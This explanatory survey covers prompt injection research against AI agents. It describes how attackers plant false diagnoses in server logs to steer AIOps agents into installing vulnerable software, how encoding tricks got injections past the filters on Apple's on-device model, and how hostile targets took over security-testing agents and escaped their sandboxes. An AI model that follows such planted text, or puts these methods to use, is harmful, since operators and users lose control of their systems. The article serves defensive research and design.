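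Companies also hire testers to attack their systems, and many testers now use agents. Mantis can't distinguish a tester's agent from a criminal's. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source security-testing agents and found that a hostile target could run code through all of them. In 11 of the 12, it could also reach secrets such as the API keys for the user's AI model. A defender who strikes back without checking who is attacking could therefore take over the computer of a tester the company hired.

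The Mantis paper notes that sandboxing, which confines an agent's commands to an isolated environment, should limit a counterstrike, because the defender gains control only of something the attacker can throw away. In practice, the isolation was often poor. In the 2026 study, attacks got from the agent's environment to the operator's machine in 10 of the 12 tools, three of which had no sandbox. Some had sandboxes with unnecessary privileges, and others let the confined part of the tool send commands to the part that controlled it.

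Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing these tools as though the part that runs commands has already been compromised. It should hold no secrets, and a separate component that it can't change should control its network traffic. This protection would work even if the model followed every injected instruction, which makes it more reliable than a filter. All four researchers worked at Cracken, which competes with the tools they criticized, though they describe the flaws in enough detail for others to check.

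### Does defensive injection still work?

Training models to resist prompt injection weakens Mantis, because it protects everyone who uses those models, including attackers. The Mantis paper answered that attackers who adapted would often need a human to supervise the agent, which would make large automated campaigns more expensive. That was plausible in 2024, but it depended on agents not learning to spot the injections themselves.

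By June 2026 Pasquini had largely given up on the original method. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* describes injections like those in Mantis as "mostly ineffective" against modern models, which can reliably identify them. This is an observation, not a result of the paper's main experiment, which tested deception without injected instructions. The deception got agents to run the defender's code in 97.8% of 180 runs, with models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the four failures, the model refused to start the security test.

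*Say Shibboleth*, from November 2026, includes a direct test of defensive injection. Pasquini and colleagues put a standard published injection into a decoy to get five attacking models to report their names. In 30 runs, none gave its real name. A decoy that required a model name before opening a connection got the right one in 14 of 15 runs. All the agents that received the injection recognized it during the attack. In 21 runs the decoy's name hadn't already revealed what it was, and in 12 of those the agents went on to call the machine a trap. A failed injection can therefore do harm by warning the attacker.

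The result of 0 out of 30 is weaker evidence against Mantis than it may seem. The injection was written as if it came from the user and interrupted the task, whereas Mantis's triggers are made to look like help with the task. It also asked for a name, which Mantis isn't designed to get from an agent. The agents didn't ignore the injection completely, since they sent 27 replies to the address it gave, with blank, made-up or borrowed names. No one appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment with Mantis's own triggers on current models.

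Better injections might make the method effective again. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that groups of agents searching together can still find injections that work on the most robust models. But those agents can try again after each failure. A decoy's injection has to work on a model the defender can't identify, and the first failure may expose the decoy.

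Researchers have meanwhile turned to decoys that don't need prompt injection. The system in *Say Shibboleth* makes agents name their model or write short texts to reach their goal. On two decoys, it correctly identified which of 15 models an agent used in 90% to 92% of runs. When the team told agents to give a false model name, the stated name was correct only 8% of the time, but the system could still identify the model by its writing style in 77% of the runs where the agent gave a false one. *Optional Traps* (2026) similarly uses fake files and a fake password so that the defense doesn't depend on how a particular model reacts to injected text.

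Stopping an attack this way is harder than identifying the attacker. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a decoy that adapts its replies to what the agent has done so far. In tests with eight agents, the decoy lowered their success rate against the real target from 95.8% to 79.2%. Mantis produced a much larger drop in 2024, but with different agents and a different target.

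## 2025 and 2026: attacks on deployed systems, and the defenses that answered them

Mantis put misleading text in a server's replies to fool attacking agents. In August 2025 Pasquini and colleagues showed that an attacker could fool the agents that maintain a server in much the same way, by putting misleading text in requests to it. Their paper, *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. When a website goes down, an AIOps (AI for IT operations) agent looks for the cause and proposes a repair, which an engineer or another agent then carries out. In his CyberWire interview, Pasquini said the team was interested in these agents because they have administrator-level rights. They can install software or reroute a network, so an attack on one could do far more damage than an attack on an email assistant.

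### How an outsider's text gets into the logs

AIOps agents work from telemetry: logs of events, measurements such as processor use, and traces of a request's path from one service to the next. An outside attacker can't edit any of these and can only use the website like any other visitor. But software usually logs errors in detail, often including what the visitor sent. If a visitor requests a page that doesn't exist, the server may log the requested address and the browser's description of itself, both of which the visitor controls.

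The team's attack tool, AIOpsDoom, first lists the places where a website accepts input. It then sends faulty requests with the attacker's text in one field after another, because an outsider can't know which fields the website logs. On SocialNet, a test application that imitates a social network, 120 requests left the text in 29 telemetry entries. The requests also cause errors, and in the main tests, more than 100 errors within a minute set off an alert that prompted the agent to investigate.

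Cloud storage has the same weakness, according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026). Whoever uploads a file chooses its name, and the log copies the name exactly. Decoys that accept uploads increase the risk, because an attacker can expect a defender's system to read whatever they write there.

### A false diagnosis

Pasquini's team first tried ordinary injections that told the agent to drop its task, but these almost never worked. They then wrote texts that gave a plausible cause for the errors and a way to fix it. For example, they might attribute the errors to a conflict between two programs and recommend going back to an older version of one of them. Once the agent installs that version, the attacker can exploit a known security hole in it.

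Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward hacking. In the AIOps attack, the attacker supplies an easy answer that lets the AI system score well without doing its job. In ordinary reward hacking, the system finds the easy way itself. Pasquini's example is a robot vacuum that earns points for the dust it collects, so it drops the same dust and picks it up again.

In the paper's worked example, the agent looked at performance data, then read the web server's logs and adopted the planted diagnosis, although logs don't normally contain repair advice. The agent also looked up the exact version of the server software, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to its report. This detail made the false diagnosis more convincing to any engineer who had to approve the repair.

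Even a model that could separate instructions from data perfectly might be vulnerable to this attack. It would ignore instructions in the logs but still use the logs as evidence about the fault, so it would also need to identify which parts an outsider had written.

### How well the attack worked

The team tested 36 setups, which combined three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The repairs added a software source controlled by the attacker, downgraded a service to a vulnerable version, or weakened a security setting. The team ran each setup five times, and the attack succeeded in about 90% of the 180 trials.

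GPT-4o accepted the false repair in 96% of trials and the newer GPT-4.1 in 84%. The hardest application to attack was a hotel-booking system, where the attack succeeded 82% of the time. The attacker could get text into its telemetry only through web addresses, whose encoding garbled the text. The team also tried agents that inspected the system on a schedule instead of waiting for an alert. The attack worked in 11 of 15 runs, even with the agent and model that had resisted it best in the main tests.

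A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's repair. Another model, o4-mini, judged this, and the team found no mistakes in the 20 cases they checked by hand. The 90% therefore measures how often the agent gave bad advice. An engineer might still have rejected that advice, but the experiment included no human reviewers. Both models tested are also old by now, and the attack worked less often on the better one.

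To test how much the wording mattered, the team replaced the false diagnoses with ten standard injections on the easiest setup. None succeeded, and in more than half of the runs the agent recognized that someone was attacking the application. The triggers in Mantis also worked best when they seemed to help with the agent's task.

Detectors caught few of the false diagnoses. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's PromptGuard 2 flagged none of them, and Data Sentinel flagged 15%. In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Koetzle and Pasquini explain that the detectors missed them because their makers had trained them on a different kind of attack, not because the products are broken. A log line that blames an error on a software version doesn't look like an attempt to take over a model. The detectors also checked each line separately, so they couldn't detect that one was out of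 place among the others. None of the detectors raised a false alarm, but two of them flagged nothing at all.

### Removing the attacker's words

For their own defense, AIOpsShield, Pasquini and colleagues gave up on recognizing attacks. It removes everything an outsider could have written, harmless or not, before the agent reads the telemetry:

1. Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs AIOpsDoom on the application with a harmless marker string in place of the attacker's text.
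2. AIOpsShield searches the telemetry for the marker. Any entry that contains it has a field that outsiders can write to.
3. A language model writes a template for each of these entries. The template separates the entry into its parts and labels the fields that held the marker as untrusted.
4. Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares new telemetry with the templates and replaces the contents of untrusted fields with labels such as "User#12".

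The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can detect that one user caused 50 failed logins without reading what that user typed. Engineers can still read the original logs.

When the team repeated its attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none worked. They did not test it against attackers who knew about the defense, and such attackers broke most of the defenses studied by Nasr and colleagues. Rewording the attack worked well against those defenses but would achieve little here, because AIOpsShield deletes the text regardless of its wording. The attacker would have to find a field the setup had missed, or input that a template failed to match. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the templates could contain mistakes and recommend checking them by hand. They argue that the defender has the advantage in finding such gaps, since the defender can read the application's source code.

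AIOpsShield also leaves the errors in place. An attacker can still cause a thousand failed logins, and the agent has to decide how to respond to them.

The evidence that AIOpsShield preserves the agent's usefulness is weak. The team gave an agent 12 tasks with no attack, three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. But it never solved five of the tasks either way, so those tasks couldn't reveal any loss. All 12 involved a wrong port setting or an unregistered database user, and neither fault depends on what a visitor typed. If an application crashed only when someone entered a particular character, the agent might need the text that AIOpsShield removes.

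The method suits telemetry because a program writes most of each entry in a fixed format, and the text a visitor contributes is usually unimportant. It wouldn't work on free text. For instance, some AIOps agents start from a support ticket, where a customer might write that the checkout page freezes after they enter a discount code. If the defense replaced the customer's words with "Ticket#12", the agent would have nothing to investigate. Pasquini and colleagues make a similar point about applications that answer questions from web pages, which need the outside text to answer.

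### The attack on Apple's on-device model

The AIOps experiments ran on test systems in a lab. Pasquini's other attack from this period targeted a widely used product, the small language model that Apple builds into its operating systems. Apps send text to the model through an interface that Apple controls. RSAC believes this interface has two filters, one for the input and one for the model's answer.

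The attack combined a Neural Exec trigger with a text-encoding trick that got the harmful text past the filters. Each test prompt contained a task for the model, a paragraph from Wikipedia and an injection that demanded harmful or offensive output. The attack worked on 76 of 100 prompts (95% confidence interval about 67% to 83%). A method from early 2024 could therefore still take over a small commercial model in late 2025.

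The experiment measured only whether the model produced the forbidden text. In a second post, *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, RSAC warns that attackers might have reached health data or family videos through apps that use the model, but it reported no tests of this. RSAC estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million people were using vulnerable apps. It counted the apps' reviews and assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one, which accounts for the tenfold range. RSAC saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside its own tests.

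RSAC does not explain how the team found a trigger for this model. The Neural Exec search needs the model's weights, and as far as RSAC knows, users and apps can't access the weights of Apple's model. The team may have optimized the trigger on a similar open model, or obtained the weights some other way. If the trigger came from another model, keeping weights secret protects a model less than the 2024 tests suggested, since triggers transferred poorly between models in those tests.

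RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple released protections against it in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026. The fix is compatible with Pasquini's weaker thesis, that current models lack a reliable separation between instructions and data. If Apple only improved the filters, the model itself may be as easy to redirect as before. If Apple retrained the model, the separation may be better, but someone would have to run the search again to find out, because a new search can produce a trigger that looks nothing like the old one. RSAC describes the fix as protection against "this attack" and reports no tests with new triggers.

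### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The main alternative to making models more resistant to attack is to accept that some attacks will succeed and design the rest of the software so that they do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

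One of the six is plan-then-execute, in which the agent chooses all its actions before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read today's calendar and then email the boss, and ordinary software holds it to that plan. An injection hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient. It can still change what the email says, so the boss might receive a false schedule or an insulting message.

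However, the agent can't change its plan in response to what it reads. If the calendar shows that a meeting has moved and the new time is in an email, the assistant can't look it up, because reading email wasn't in the plan. This limit is tolerable for sending a schedule, but an agent investigating a broken website has to choose each step based on what it found in the last one. Pasquini and colleagues argue in the AIOps paper that defenses based on fixed policies or expected behavior are hard to apply to such open-ended work.

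An AIOps agent could still use a looser form of the idea. Its designers might let the model that reads the logs choose only from a list of approved repairs, such as restarting a service or restoring its last working configuration. An attacker could then cause an unnecessary restart but couldn't get the agent to install software from an unknown source. The agent also couldn't fix any fault whose repair wasn't on the list.

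Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defenses depend on the current kind of language model, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs. Their position is close to Pasquini's weaker thesis. The group included researchers at Google, IBM and ETH Zurich.

Pasquini recommends sandboxing AIOps agents and having a person confirm any high-stakes action. Confirmation helps only if the person notices that something is wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. The AIOps agents also added accurate details to a false diagnosis, which made it harder for a reviewer to spot.

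Limits on actions can fail too. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and contributor to the software-security organization OWASP, gave examples in a talk reported by Poireault (2026) in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. In some attacks, a list of permitted commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. Fogel also discussed a rule from Meta, under which an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three things: private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He considers the rule useful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two. The AIOps attack suggests why, since an agent that installs a vulnerable program does damage even if it can't send data anywhere.

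Some developers are now building such limits into their tools. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system for cloud engineering that gives an agent only the permissions its task needs and isolates its work. In tests, every run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure. Apple lets app developers set when a Siri action requires the user to authenticate. According to Crosley's *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, developers can make Apple's default rule stricter, but the app won't build if they try to weaken it.

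### How often current models give in

AI companies now publish the success rates of prompt injection attacks in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. The rates depend heavily on the model's task and how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat compared results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Digital Applied (2026) took later figures from the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

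| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

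The graphical-interface results show why a single-attempt rate can mislead. An attacker who can send many emails or edit many web pages gets many attempts, and with 200 of them most attacks on Opus 4.6 eventually succeeded. Still, the rate rose more slowly than it would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. In that case, eight attempts would have been enough:

1 − (1 − 0.178)⁸ ≈ 0.79

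Some test scenarios were therefore probably much harder to attack than others. The later coding test may have used stronger attacks, so the results for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 don't necessarily mean that the newer model was worse.

Accounts differ on how well the June models resist injections. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that the model and its safeguards became less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic didn't report this prominently enough. They may both be right. Anthropic places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on its coding and computer-use tests, so if Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8, it did worse than Mythos Preview.

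TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the injection came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. Both companies have released newer models since.

A model with a very low injection rate may still be vulnerable to false evidence of the kind used in the AIOps attack. Opus 4.8, whose injection rate in coding was 2.09%, was also one of the models in Pasquini's 2026 study of security-testing agents, where deception without injected instructions almost always worked. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a model that has learned to ignore injected instructions can evidently still be misled by false information.
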